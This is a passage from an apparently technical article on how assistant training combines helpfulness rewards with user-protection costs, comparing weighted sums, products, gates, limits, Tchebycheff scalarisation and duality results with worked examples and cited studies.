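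Many developers simply choose the weights. Manir and Oates, whose supportive-dialogue system picks the best of several candidate replies, set theirs by hand:

U = 1.00·autonomy − 1.00·dependency − 1.25·coercion + 0.35·supportiveness

Each quality has a score from 1 to 5. One point of coercion cancels 1.25 points of autonomy, or about 3.6 points of supportiveness (1.25/0.35). Raising supportiveness from 1 to 5 adds only 1.4 to the total, which is too little to offset two extra points of dependency. That may be right for an anxious user who keeps asking for reassurance, but the researchers chose the weights by judgement, and they suggest learning the weights from people's preferences or from the outcomes of long interactions.

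### Products and safe-completion training

Multiplying the task reward by the safety score makes the exchange rate depend on the reply. A small extra cost Δc lowers h·s by h·Δc, and a small extra task reward Δh raises it by s·Δh. These cancel when

Δh = (h/s)·Δc

For reply B in version 1, the rate is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. For an equally helpful reply with a safety score of 0.2, it is 3. The more harmful a reply already is, the more helpfulness it takes to offset further harm, and at s = 0 the product is 0 however helpful the reply is. In version 1, the products are 0 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.1 for C.

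OpenAI multiplies the scores in safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that the company's earlier models learned to judge the request and either comply or refuse. This made them sensitive to wording. The reasoning model o3, for example, fully answered a request for dangerous technical details in one phrasing and refused it in another. Safe-completion training judges the reply instead.

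The training method has two stages. In the first, a model receives a prompt along with the relevant safety policy, reasons about the policy and answers. A judge removes unsafe answers, and a new model trains on the rest without seeing the policy text. The new model learns to choose between answering directly, giving general guidance without the restricted details, and declining with an explanation and alternatives.

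The second stage is reinforcement learning on the reward

r = h·s

The safety score s is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and between 0 and 1 for a borderline, minor violation. The helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1, can be high either because the reply does what the user asked or because it serves the user's wellbeing and underlying goals with a clear explanation or a safe alternative.

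This broader definition of help matters because a product can't go below 0. Under a narrow definition, a bare refusal with h = 0 would score the same as a catastrophic reply with s = 0, so training would not favor the refusal. Under the broader one, a refusal that offers good alternatives earns a positive h and scores higher than the catastrophic reply. In the medicine example, reply C's task reward would rise if the assistant declined to endorse her decision but told her how to reach a pharmacist.

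Yuan and colleagues say that the training aims to "maximize helpfulness while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but their formula lets helpfulness outweigh a minor violation. A reply with a safety score of s = 0.8 and a helpfulness score of h = 1 gets a reward of 0.8, while a fully compliant reply with h = 0.7 gets only 0.7. Only a reply with s = 0 is sure to score below every compliant reply that is at all helpful. A developer could make the rule stricter by squaring the safety score, which would lower the first reply's reward to 0.64, but that would still be higher than the reward for a compliant reply with h = 0.6. Raising s to any power changes how much extra helpfulness is needed to offset a violation, but doesn't prevent the offset. How much this matters in practice depends on how often the safety model gives scores between 0 and 1.

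The researchers tested the method on two pairs of models. The controlled pair had the same architecture and training recipe except for safety training, which taught one model to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so GPT-5's better results can't be attributed to the new safety training alone.

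Each model wrote four replies to each of about 9,000 prompts taken from ChatGPT use. A reasoning model marked each reply safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies safer on prompts with unclear intent and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones, though safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. In the production pair, GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones.

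Helpfulness rose in both pairs. In the controlled pair, it rose slightly on benign and unclear prompts but by more than one point on malicious ones. The rating scale explains part of that larger gain, because a bare refusal scores 1, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3, and the training explicitly rewards replacing bare refusals with safety education or useful alternatives.

The researchers averaged helpfulness only over replies that the grader had marked safe. This stops a model from getting credit for helpful replies that break the policy, but it also means each model's average covers a different set of replies. A model that answered easy requests well and broke the policy on every hard one would have an excellent average, because the average would exclude its replies to the hard requests.

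The human ratings avoid this problem, since reviewers compared two replies to the same prompt whether or not they were safe. Between three and five people judged each comparison, on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Pair | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: safe-completion against refusal training | 0.90 against 0.87 | 0.53 against 0.30 |
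| Production: GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | 0.90 against 0.85 | 0.56 against 0.32 |

Ties make up the rest of the helpfulness comparisons. In the controlled pair, the share of replies that reviewers gave the lowest of four grades, plainly unsafe, fell by a third. This is good evidence that OpenAI's new training method gives a better balance than its old one. It doesn't show that a product works better than a weighted sum or a gate, because both stages of training changed together and the researchers did not try another formula for the reward.

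The results also provide little evidence about user protection, because the prompt categories did not include self-harm, emotional dependence or sycophancy. About 67% of the prompts concerned illegal activity, 14% hate, 9% erotic content and 10% sensitive information such as other people's personal data.

### Gates and switches

A gate gives a reply its task reward only if the reply's protection cost is at or below a threshold t. In version 1, B and C both pass at a threshold of 0.2, and B gets the higher reward. Only C passes at 0.1. The gate provides no incentive to reduce harm further below the threshold. Near the threshold, a small scoring error can decide whether a reply gets any reward. With a threshold of 0.2, B's reward drops from 0.6 to 0 if the judge gives it a cost of 0.21 instead of 0.20.

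*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that a product and a gate are equivalent when the gating score can only be 0 or 1. When the score varies continuously, the product works like a soft gate that lowers the reward gradually, without a threshold.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) switched between two reward models, one trained on safety comparisons and the other on helpfulness comparisons. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit an unsafe reply or if the reply's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then rescaled the reward to balance it with the KL penalty.

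Suppose A, B and C have safety scores of 0, 0.8 and 1 in version 1. The winner then depends on whether someone tagged the medicine prompt. With a tag, helpfulness is ignored and C wins. Without one, A is below the 0.15 threshold and gets its safety score of 0 as its reward, while B and C get their task rewards of 0.6 and 0.1, so B wins. The switch can also rank an unsafe response above a safe one when the unsafe response scores just below the threshold. If A's safety score were 0.14, that would be its reward, and it would rank above C, whose reward is 0.1.

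On Meta's safety test set, only 55% of the unsafe replies scored below the 0.15 threshold, though 89% of the replies that did were unsafe. On untagged prompts, the unsafe replies that the threshold missed would have been rewarded only for their helpfulness.

Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, designed a harsher gate for assistants that write e-mails and messages using private information. L is the share of sensitive items that a message reveals to someone who shouldn't have them, and H is its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1 and both scored by a language model. With the researchers' main settings, the reward is

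R = −min(√L + H² + b₁, 1) if L > 0

R = b₂ + (1 − b₂)·H² if L = 0

The constants b₁ and b₂ set the basic penalty for leaking and the basic reward for not leaking. Because of the square root, even a small leak carries a large penalty. The penalty for a leak also grows with the message's helpfulness. With b₁ = 0, a message that reveals one item in four scores −0.54 if its helpfulness is 0.2 and −1 if it is 0.9. The researchers wanted to stop the model from learning to leak a little in order to be more helpful.

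PrivAct uses this reward to choose training examples instead of training on it directly. One copy of a model drafts a message, a second checks it and a third revises it. PrivAct samples several outputs at each step and counts those with a reward of at least 0.5 as good and the rest as bad. The reward for a check is the average reward of the revisions that follow from it. The models then learn from pairs of good and bad outputs.

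For the final message, this sorting discards most of the formula's detail. Every message with a leak has a negative reward, so it counts as bad however severe the leak and however helpful the message. For messages without a leak, b₂ determines how helpful they must be to count as good. The second column of the table follows from the formula, and the other two give the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model:

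| b₂ | Helpfulness needed to count as good | Messages that leaked | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 12.1% | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 9.6% | 0.78 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 6.3% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.5% | 0.64 |

Before training, the system leaked in 9.7% of messages and had an average helpfulness of 0.71. Setting b₂ to 0.45 improved both, while setting it to 0 made the messages more helpful but increased leaks. Privacy and helpfulness still trade off here, and b₂ controls the balance much as λ does in a weighted sum. The gate prevents leaks from being rewarded, but the trained model can still leak. Even with b₂ at 0.45, when the system wrote ten messages for each of the 99 test cases, at least one message leaked in 32% of cases.

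The measured effect on helpfulness can also depend on the judge. For Mistral-7B, another small open model, a setting of 0.3 reduced leaks from 20.0% to 11.4% and slightly raised helpfulness, from 0.84 to 0.86. The judge behind those figures agreed well with people about leaks but only moderately about helpfulness. When GPT-4o scored the same messages, leaks also fell, from 28.8% to 21.0%, but helpfulness dropped from 0.71 to 0.47. For Llama-3.1-8B at 0.45, both measures improved under both judges.

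### Strict priority and limits

Strict priority compares replies on protection first and uses task reward only to break ties. In version 1 it picks C, because a cost of 0 is lower than B's 0.2, and it would do so even if B were perfectly helpful. When costs vary continuously, exact ties are rare, so helpfulness rarely affects the choice. Developers who use a priority order therefore tend to add thresholds. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) trains coding agents on rewards in a fixed order, which form a chain of gates because the system calculates a lower reward only after the higher one has passed its threshold.

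A limit on the average cost works differently because it applies to the policy as a whole. Suppose the developer sets the limit, d, to 0.1 in version 1. The best policy then gives B half the time and C half the time, for an average task reward of 0.35. At d = 0.2, the best policy always gives B, for a reward of 0.6. At d = 0.4, it gives B three-quarters of the time and A one-quarter, for an average reward of 0.7.

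The exchange rate is the task reward gained per unit of extra harm the limit allows. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.25 task reward, or 2.5 per unit of harm. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.1, or 0.5 per unit. The option with the highest weighted sum changes at these same two weights, 2.5 and 0.5. Training methods use this connection to enforce a limit. With many prompts, the best policy allows harm wherever it adds the most task reward, so the average can stay within the limit while users with one kind of problem suffer most of the harm.

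Manir and Oates propose a limit that changes with the user's state. Their system estimates her vulnerability, m, from a written profile of her goals, boundaries and current stress. On 400 synthetic test cases, the estimate had a correlation of 0.67 with the vulnerability labels. The system should then choose

the reply with the highest U whose risk is at most κ(m)

where κ(m) is the highest risk allowed for a user with that level of vulnerability. Since the limit applies to each reply, it is a gate with a moving threshold, and no user pays for a safer reply to somebody else. The paper gives no values for κ, however, and the pipeline that it describes simply picks the reply with the highest U. In the experiments, the vulnerability estimate only made the wording of one of the five candidate replies less varied. The results therefore don't test the variable limit.

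The value of a stricter limit for vulnerable users also depends on the quality of the replies that meet it. With a threshold of 0.2 for most users and 0.1 for a vulnerable one, the assistant would discuss the risks with most people who want to stop their medicine but decline to talk to the person who may need the discussion most. If C's cost for the vulnerable user were 0.3, instead of the 0 assumed for simplicity, neither B nor C would meet the limit, and the developer would need a better reply or a rule for choosing when no reply meets it.

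### Comparisons between rules

Few experiments compare these rules on user protection. *FACES* (2026), a paper on emotional-support conversations, comes closest. It scored the same candidate replies to 369 prompts under four rules. The rate of critical failures was 2.4% for a weighted sum and 0.0% for each of the others: a gate, a geometric mean (which, like a product, is zero if any score is zero) and a rule based on the worst weighted shortfall. The weighted sum could give high rewards to replies that showed a good understanding of the user but used an unsuitable support strategy. The comparison used existing replies, so it shows which ones each rule would reward but not how a model would behave after training with that rule.

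Results from training experiments on other subjects are more mixed. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compared a product with hard gates as ways to keep replies short during training on human preferences. The product preserved the task reward, while the gated versions did worse and produced replies that were too short.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers rewarded small models for answers that were both correct and brief. They tried a simple sum, the minimum of the two scores, a tuned Lagrange multiplier and several other rules. Under every rule, accuracy on new problems fell to between 0.38 and 0.44 of its reference level. A weak KL penalty added to the sum didn't prevent the drop, and a strong one kept the model from learning.

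## Which optimal policies can be reached

A developer who trains with a weighted sum can vary the weights and compare the resulting policies, but some policies may never appear, whatever the weights. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to decision problems with uncertain models, separates the question of whether optimising a combined score gives a Pareto optimal policy from the question of whether every Pareto optimal policy can be found this way, with a suitable choice of combined score. The answers depend on which policies the developer allows, and especially on whether the assistant may choose its reply at random.

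### Positive weights

Any policy that maximises E[h] − λE[c] with λ above 0 is Pareto optimal. If another policy did at least as well on both scores and strictly better on one, its weighted sum would be higher, because both scores count towards the sum. The original policy would then not have maximised the sum.

This argument assumes that training finds the true maximum, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the problem. It holds for policies that randomise and for deterministic policies, which always give the same reply to the same prompt. It also holds for the policies that a particular network can represent, although the maximising policy is then Pareto optimal only among those.

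The proof fails when a weight is zero, because improving the ignored score then adds nothing to the sum. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five options and two scores, where higher is better on both. One option scores 0.8 and 0.2, and another scores 0.8 and 0.7. Maximising the first score alone can return either of them. The worse one is only "weakly" Pareto optimal, which means that no alternative improves every score at once, though one may improve some scores without lowering the others. A developer who trains on helpfulness alone runs the same risk. If two replies are equally helpful, training won't favour the less harmful one, though even a very small λ would break the tie.

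### From the Pareto front back to the weights

The converse, that every Pareto optimal policy is optimal for some weight, is harder to prove. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove it in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, provided that policies may randomise.

The proof relies on convexity. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its average task reward and average protection cost. An assistant that follows one policy 30% of the time and another 70% of the time has averages on the line between their two points. Changing the percentages reaches every other point on that line, so the set of achievable averages is convex.

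If a point is Pareto optimal, no achievable point is better on both scores, so the achievable set does not overlap the region of better points. Both sets are convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. The slope of that line gives the λ at which the policy at that point is optimal.

Convexity is less obvious in a conversation with several turns, because a reply changes which prompts come next. Lu and colleagues prove that it still holds when there are finitely many states and actions and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. They say researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets were irregularly shaped, and had blamed weighted sums for missing parts of the front.

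The separating line may be horizontal or vertical, in which case one of the weights is zero. Qiu and colleagues show that positive weights are enough to reach every Pareto optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions, because the achievable set is then a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners.

But a weight that makes a policy optimal may make many others optimal too. In version 1 of the medicine example, the good discussion of the risks (reply B) is at a corner, so it is optimal for a wide range of weights. An equal mixture of B and the refusal (reply C) is on the flat side between them. Only λ = 2.5 makes that mixture optimal, and at 2.5 every other mixture of B and C is equally good. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to corners, and that a tiny error in the weight moves the result from a side to a corner.

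### A reply that no weight selects

In version 2, reply B is a vague discussion with a task reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0.4. Suppose the assistant must be deterministic, so that it always encourages the user (A), always discusses the risks (B) or always declines (C). None of these policies beats another on both scores, so all three are Pareto optimal.

For B to have the highest weighted sum, it would have to beat A and C:

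0.4 − 0.4λ > 1 − λ, which requires λ above 1

0.4 − 0.4λ > 0.1, which requires λ below 0.75

No weight satisfies both conditions. Training gives A when λ is below 0.9 and C when it is above. Qiu and colleagues state more generally that, with deterministic policies, positive weights yield only Pareto optimal policies but can miss some of them.

If the assistant may randomise, B stops being Pareto optimal. Consider a lottery that declines 60% of the time and encourages the user 40% of the time. Its averages are

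E[h] = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.46

E[c] = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40

The lottery has the same average cost as B and a higher average task reward. With A's share reduced to 36%, it beats B on both scores, at 0.424 and 0.36. The theorem therefore still holds, because weighting the rewards fails to reach B only when B is not on the front.

The lottery is nevertheless a poor way to protect users. Of every 1,000 who send this message, about 400 get a reply encouraging them to stop their medicine, the other 600 get a refusal, and nobody gets a discussion of the risks. If the costs are accurate forecasts, the expected total harm is the same as if all 1,000 had received B. But a user-protection requirement is meant to protect the person in the conversation. A user who draws A gets a reply with a cost of 1.0 when one with a cost of 0.4 was available, and refusing other users does not reduce her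 risk.

She can also ask for a new answer. If she does so twice and the three answers are independent, her chance of seeing A at least once is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. With an assistant that always gives B, she would never see A.

The lottery beats B only because Pareto optimality is defined by comparing averages. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the definition to compare whole distributions of returns. When the distributions are compared, the lottery has no clear advantage over B on cost, because more users get a reply with a cost of 0 but more also get one with a cost of 1.

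### Products and the order of averaging

Multiplying the task reward by the safety score picks B in version 2, because the products are 0 for A, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for B and 0.1 for C. A weighted sum never picks B. Points with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, and B is set back from the line between A and C, so at least one of them always scores higher than B. Points with equal products lie on a curve, so a point that is set back in this way can still have the highest product.

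This works only because training multiplies the scores of each reply and then averages the results. The lottery's average product is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, well below B's. If a developer averaged the scores first and then multiplied, the lottery would get 0.46 × 0.60 = 0.276 and beat B. The harmless refusals that other users receive can make up for a reply with a safety score of 0 only if the scores are averaged first.

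So maximizing the product selects a policy that is not Pareto optimal once lotteries are allowed. That may be an advantage for user protection, since the policies that beat B do so by giving some users the worst reply.

### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Another way to reach points like B is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall. For each score, the developer works out the best average that any policy could achieve on that score alone, and measures how far a policy falls short of it. With h* for the highest achievable task reward and c* for the lowest achievable cost, training would

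minimise max{ w₁(h* − E[h]), w₂(E[c] − c*) }

Qiu and colleagues also add a small constant to each shortfall, but this version omits it. In the medicine example, h* is 1 and c* is 0. The table compares the options in version 2, with each shortfall given a weight of 1.

| Policy | E[h] | E[c] | Weighted sum at λ = 0.9 | Average product | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
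| Always B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Always C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 40% A, 60% C | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

Tchebycheff scalarisation selects B because B's largest shortfall on any reward is smaller than that of any other deterministic policy. No weighted sum could select B. Qiu and colleagues show that Tchebycheff scalarisation can find every Pareto optimal deterministic policy.

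With randomisation, Tchebycheff weights give the developer finer control than a weighted sum. At λ = 0.9, the weighted sum gives A, C and every mixture of them the same score. Tchebycheff weights can select a particular mixture because each one has its own ratio of shortfalls. The lottery with 40% A falls short by 0.54 on task reward and 0.40 on cost, so setting w₂/w₁ to 0.54/0.40 = 1.35 selects that lottery.

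This control doesn't solve the problem of the user who draws A, because the shortfalls are still averages. With weights of 1, the best policy overall encourages the user 47% of the time. A developer who wants B has to rule out lotteries or score each reply separately.

The basic method can also return a policy that is only weakly Pareto optimal, because reducing the smaller shortfall doesn't change the maximum. A smooth version replaces the maximum with a formula in which every shortfall has some effect. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to problems with several objectives and separate safety limits. They prove that every policy that is Pareto optimal among the safe ones can then be found with some choice of positive weights, and that all the optimal policies for a given choice of weights have the same average on each objective. The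 proof assumes that some policy meets the safety limits with room to spare and that policies can be randomised. They leave deterministic policies to future work.

Li and colleagues also warn against finding the front without the limits and then deleting the unsafe policies, because the best safe policy can be missing from that front if an unsafe one outperforms it. In Version 1, if helpfulness is the only objective, the front without a limit contains only A. Deleting A because it breaks a limit of 0.2 leaves nothing, although B is the most helpful policy that meets the limit.

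### Limits and strong duality

A developer who sets a limit d on the average cost still usually trains on a weighted sum, so it matters whether the two problems have the same solution. For a given weight λ, let

D(λ) = the highest value of E[h] − λ(E[c] − d) over all policies

For each λ, this value is an upper bound on the best task reward achievable within the limit. The best policy within the limit has E[c] ≤ d, so the bracket is zero or negative, and subtracting λ times the bracket cannot lower that policy's score. Strong duality means that the lowest of these bounds equals the constrained optimum.

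The standard condition for strong duality is that at least one policy meets all the limits at once, with room to spare. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) draw on a 2019 proof that strong duality holds for constrained reinforcement learning even though the problem is not convex in the policy.

For a single limit, this follows from the convexity of the achievable averages. Let P(d) be the highest task reward achievable within a limit of d. An equal mix of the best policies for two limits earns at least the average of their task rewards and stays within the average of the two limits. The graph of P(d) is therefore concave, so at any point a straight line can touch it and lie on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that line is the required λ. The condition about room to spare excludes the left-hand end of the graph, where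 the slope could be infinite.

In version 2, the best task reward within a limit d is P(d) = 0.1 + 0.9d for d from 0 to 1, so the slope is 0.9. For d = 0.4, the constrained optimum is 0.46, which the lottery achieves. At λ = 0.9, A and C both give 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46 and B gives 0.40, so the bound equals the optimum.

Without randomisation, the best policy within a limit of 0.4 is B, which has a task reward of 0.40, while the lowest bound is still 0.46. The difference of 0.06 is the duality gap, which arises because B lies below the line between A and C.

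### When the right weight gives the wrong policy

Strong duality gives a developer the optimal value, but not necessarily a policy that achieves it within the limit. The best policy within the limit always maximises the weighted sum at the right λ, but other policies may too. At λ = 0.9 in version 2, a policy of always encouraging the user has the same weighted sum as the lottery, but its average cost is more than twice the limit.

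Calvo-Fullana and colleagues construct a small problem in which every choice of weights fails. A robot moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible at R₀.

A robot that flips a fair coin at every step solves the problem. It spends a third of its time in each place, which meets both requirements and leaves the most time for R₀. Now replace the requirements with weights, so that each step earns 1 at R₀, λ₁ at R₁ and λ₂ at R₂:

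- If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to R₀ as often as possible, which is half the time. No such policy can spend a third of its time at both R₁ and R₂.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and is the larger weight, the best policy goes to R₁ and stays there. If λ₂ is above 1 and larger, the best policy stays at R₂.
- If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same wherever the robot is, so every policy is optimal.

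The last case includes the coin-flipping policy, as the theory predicts, but training on those weights does not favor it over any other. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that limits can specify tasks that fixed weights cannot. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' result that some weights make the desired policy optimal, because those weights also make other policies optimal.

Such ties are probably common, because a problem with limits often has only random optimal policies. Any weights that make one of these policies optimal must also make a deterministic policy optimal, since a problem with fixed weights always has a deterministic optimum.

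The researchers' remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the system runs, so that it switches between policies. In their simulation of the three places, the robot alternated between always leaving R₁ and always staying there. Neither behaviour met the requirements on its own, but their average over time did. Similarly, an assistant in version 2 would alternate between periods of encouraging every user and periods of refusing every user, with an average cost of 0.4 over time.

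### How a KL penalty makes the optimum unique

Most assistants are trained with a KL penalty, which removes ties by leaving only one optimal policy for each λ. Suppose two different policies were both optimal for the same λ. An equal mixture of the two would have the average of their weighted sums, but its KL penalty would be lower than the average of theirs because KL divergence is strictly convex. The mixture would therefore score higher than both, so neither could have been optimal.

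The single optimum has an explicit formula:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((h(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to 1. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives the same form when the penalty is for departing from the current policy.

The next table applies the formula to version 2, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each of the three replies a third of the time.

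| λ | Optimum without the penalty | Optimum with the penalty (A / B / C) | Average cost with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Always A | 60% / 18% / 22% | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | Any mixture of A and C | 39% / 22% / 39% | 0.48 |
| 0.94 | Always C | 31% / 22% / 47% | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | Always C | 21% / 21% / 58% | 0.30 |

Without the penalty, raising λ from just below 0.9 to just above it changes the average cost from 1 to 0. With the penalty, the cost falls smoothly, and a developer can find the weight that meets a limit of 0.4. Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this by adding a bonus for randomness to every score. Each set of positive weights then has a single best combination of averages, which changes continuously with the weights. In the monitoring problem, the same kind of penalty with a coin-flipping robot as the reference would make the coin flip the only optimum when both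 weights equal 1.

The penalty slightly lowers the task reward. The policy at λ = 0.94 has a task reward of 0.45, compared with 0.46 for the lottery at the same average cost. Lu and colleagues saw the effect in a simulated hopping robot, where stronger bonuses made training steadier but the strongest one they tried lowered final performance.

A unique optimal policy can still choose among replies at random. The policy at λ = 0.94 encourages 31% of users to stop their medicine, and that share depends heavily on the reference model. If the reference model gave B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, the optimum with the same β and λ would be 12% A, 69% B and 19% C. The average cost would still be 0.40, but far fewer users would receive the worst reply. The fine-tuning before reinforcement learning therefore affects user protection in a way that can't be seen from the weight or the limit on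 average cost.

The formula also shows why the condition about room to spare is needed. If the reference model ever gives A, no finite λ reduces A's probability to exactly zero, so a limit of 0 on the average cost would require an infinite λ.

### What a network can represent

All these results assume the policy can assign any probabilities to the possible responses to each prompt. A real assistant is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour, so the convexity argument fails.

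Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, bound the damage for a language model with a KL penalty. They make three assumptions:

- No task reward exceeds B in size, and no reply is further than B from any limit.
- For any policy and any prompt, some setting of the parameters comes within ν of the policy. This applies both to the total difference in probabilities and to the KL divergence from the reference model.
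- Some setting of the parameters meets every limit by a margin of more than Bν.

The duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest bound and the best value the network can achieve within the limits, is then at most

(β + B + B·Σλ)·ν

where Σλ is the sum of the multipliers for slightly tightened limits. Each term comes from replacing an ideal policy with the nearest one that the network can represent. The replacement changes the average reward by at most Bν and the KL charge by at most βν. It also changes the average for each limit by at most Bν, and each of those changes counts λ times.

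With β = 0.1, B = 1 and multipliers that sum to 1, the bound is 2.1ν. If ν is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.021, which is small for a task reward between 0 and 1. If ν is 0.2, the bound is 0.42, which is too large to be of much use to the developer. Strict limits also loosen the bound. If the multipliers sum to 20, it is ten times as large for the same ν.

The result gives a reason to expect small gaps from large, flexible networks, but it doesn't give a number for any particular assistant. To get one, a developer would need to know ν, which covers every possible policy. The bound also applies to the best parameters, which training may not find.

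Chen and colleagues tested constrained training on models that translate questions into database queries. Their 3-billion-parameter model reached 82.0% accuracy on one benchmark, compared with 79.3% when they reran a method with hand-designed rewards. This suggests that limits can work for real networks, but these limits applied to things such as format and length, and they did not measure the duality gap.

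### Conflicts hidden in a single learned reward

The guarantees apply only to the scores the developer has modelled. If the protection cost misses some kind of harm, a policy can be Pareto optimal under those scores even though another policy would be just as helpful and protect users better. The problem is worse when a reward model has already merged several objectives into one number, because the developer can then no longer vary their weights.

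The usual way of collecting preferences encourages this. Suppose half the raters choose reply A and half choose reply C. A standard reward model gives the two replies equal scores, as it would if they differed only in wording. Training then doesn't favor either reply, although one encourages the user to stop her medicine and the other turns her away.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let raters call two options incomparable, as well as prefer either one or call them equivalent. "Incomparable" means that each option is better on a different objective. The method uses these answers to learn a separate score for each objective, so the developer can set the weights afterwards.

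The extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues describe how a reasonable model should behave in extreme cases. For instance, "incomparable" should be the most likely answer when one option is far better on one objective and far worse on another. They prove that, with two or more objectives, no such model has a convex loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Roughly, this is because "incomparable" should be likely when A is much more helpful and C much safer, likely again when the two are swapped, and less likely in between, where the options are equivalent. The loss for that answer should therefore be low at both ends and higher in the middle, and a convex function can't have that shape.

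As a result, fitting the model may not find the best solution, which is why the researchers' error bound includes a term that does not vanish. *Safe RLHF*, by Dai and colleagues, avoids the merged score more simply by having raters score helpfulness and protection separately, but this requires raters who can judge one without being swayed by the other.

### The price of one fixed set of weights

Even with separate scores, the same λ applies to every prompt, but people may accept a trade-off in some situations and treat a rule as absolute in others. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how much is lost by using fixed weights when both kinds of situation occur.

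In their model, copies of an agent repeatedly choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. After each round, only the copies that took the rewarded action multiply. In some situations people reward the task part of the time, and in others they never do. A population grows fastest in the long run if it takes each action as often as people reward it. The researchers define a policy's regret as the amount by which its long-run growth falls short of this maximum.

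The agent with fixed weights looks at the stakes, meaning how much the task is worth and how much the rule matters. Its probability of completing the task is

σ(θ₁ · task stakes − θ₂ · conduct stakes)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights. This is what the formula for the KL penalty gives when there are two actions and the reference model chooses between them evenly.

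If θ₁ is positive, the probability that the agent completes a task approaches 1 as the task's value grows, even where people never reward completing it. If θ₁ is zero, the agent ignores the task's value and completes it at most half the time, which is too cautious wherever people usually want it done. Brennan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even the best fixed weights have positive regret whenever some situations call for an absolute rule.

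In their example, 144 situations are equally likely, and 60 of them have an absolute rule. The best fixed weights have a regret of 0.074. When the conduct stakes are 2.5, where absolute rules apply, the agent breaks the rule more than half the time once the task stakes exceed 3.4. A policy that learns a separate probability for each situation has a regret of 0.005 after 20,000 rounds. It needs about nine encounters with each situation to outperform the fixed weights, and it still breaks an absolute rule about 0.7% of the time.

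These results are consistent with the theorem that weights reach the whole Pareto front. The theorem takes the scores as given and concerns averages, whereas Brennan and colleagues ask whether the policy matches people's judgement in each situation. If the protection cost rose sharply wherever a rule should be absolute, one weight could handle both kinds of situation. Capping the scores also helps. If task rewards never exceed 1 and λ is above 1, a reply with a cost of 1 always scores below a harmless refusal. Replies with milder violations can still score above a refusal, and raising λ to prevent this makes the assistant too cautious elsewhere.

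The model is idealised, with two actions, known stakes and a simple rule for which copies survive, so the fifteenfold difference in regret is not an estimate for any deployed assistant. The policy that learns from each situation also depends entirely on what people reward.

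## Solving the constrained problem

After setting a limit d on the average protection cost, a developer still has to find the policy and the weight λ. The best policy depends on λ, and the right λ depends on how much harm that policy does, so the usual method alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and correcting λ.

### The best policy at a given weight

For one prompt and a fixed λ, training tries to maximise

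Σ π(y)·[h(y) − λc(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Suppose we move a tiny amount of probability from one reply to another. If that raises the total, the policy wasn't optimal. At the optimum, then, adding a little probability must be worth the same for every reply. Differentiating the sum shows what it is worth:

h(y) − λc(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β

Setting this equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives the formula from the previous section:

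π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((h(y) − λc(y))/β)

The sign ∝ means that we still have to divide by the total, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

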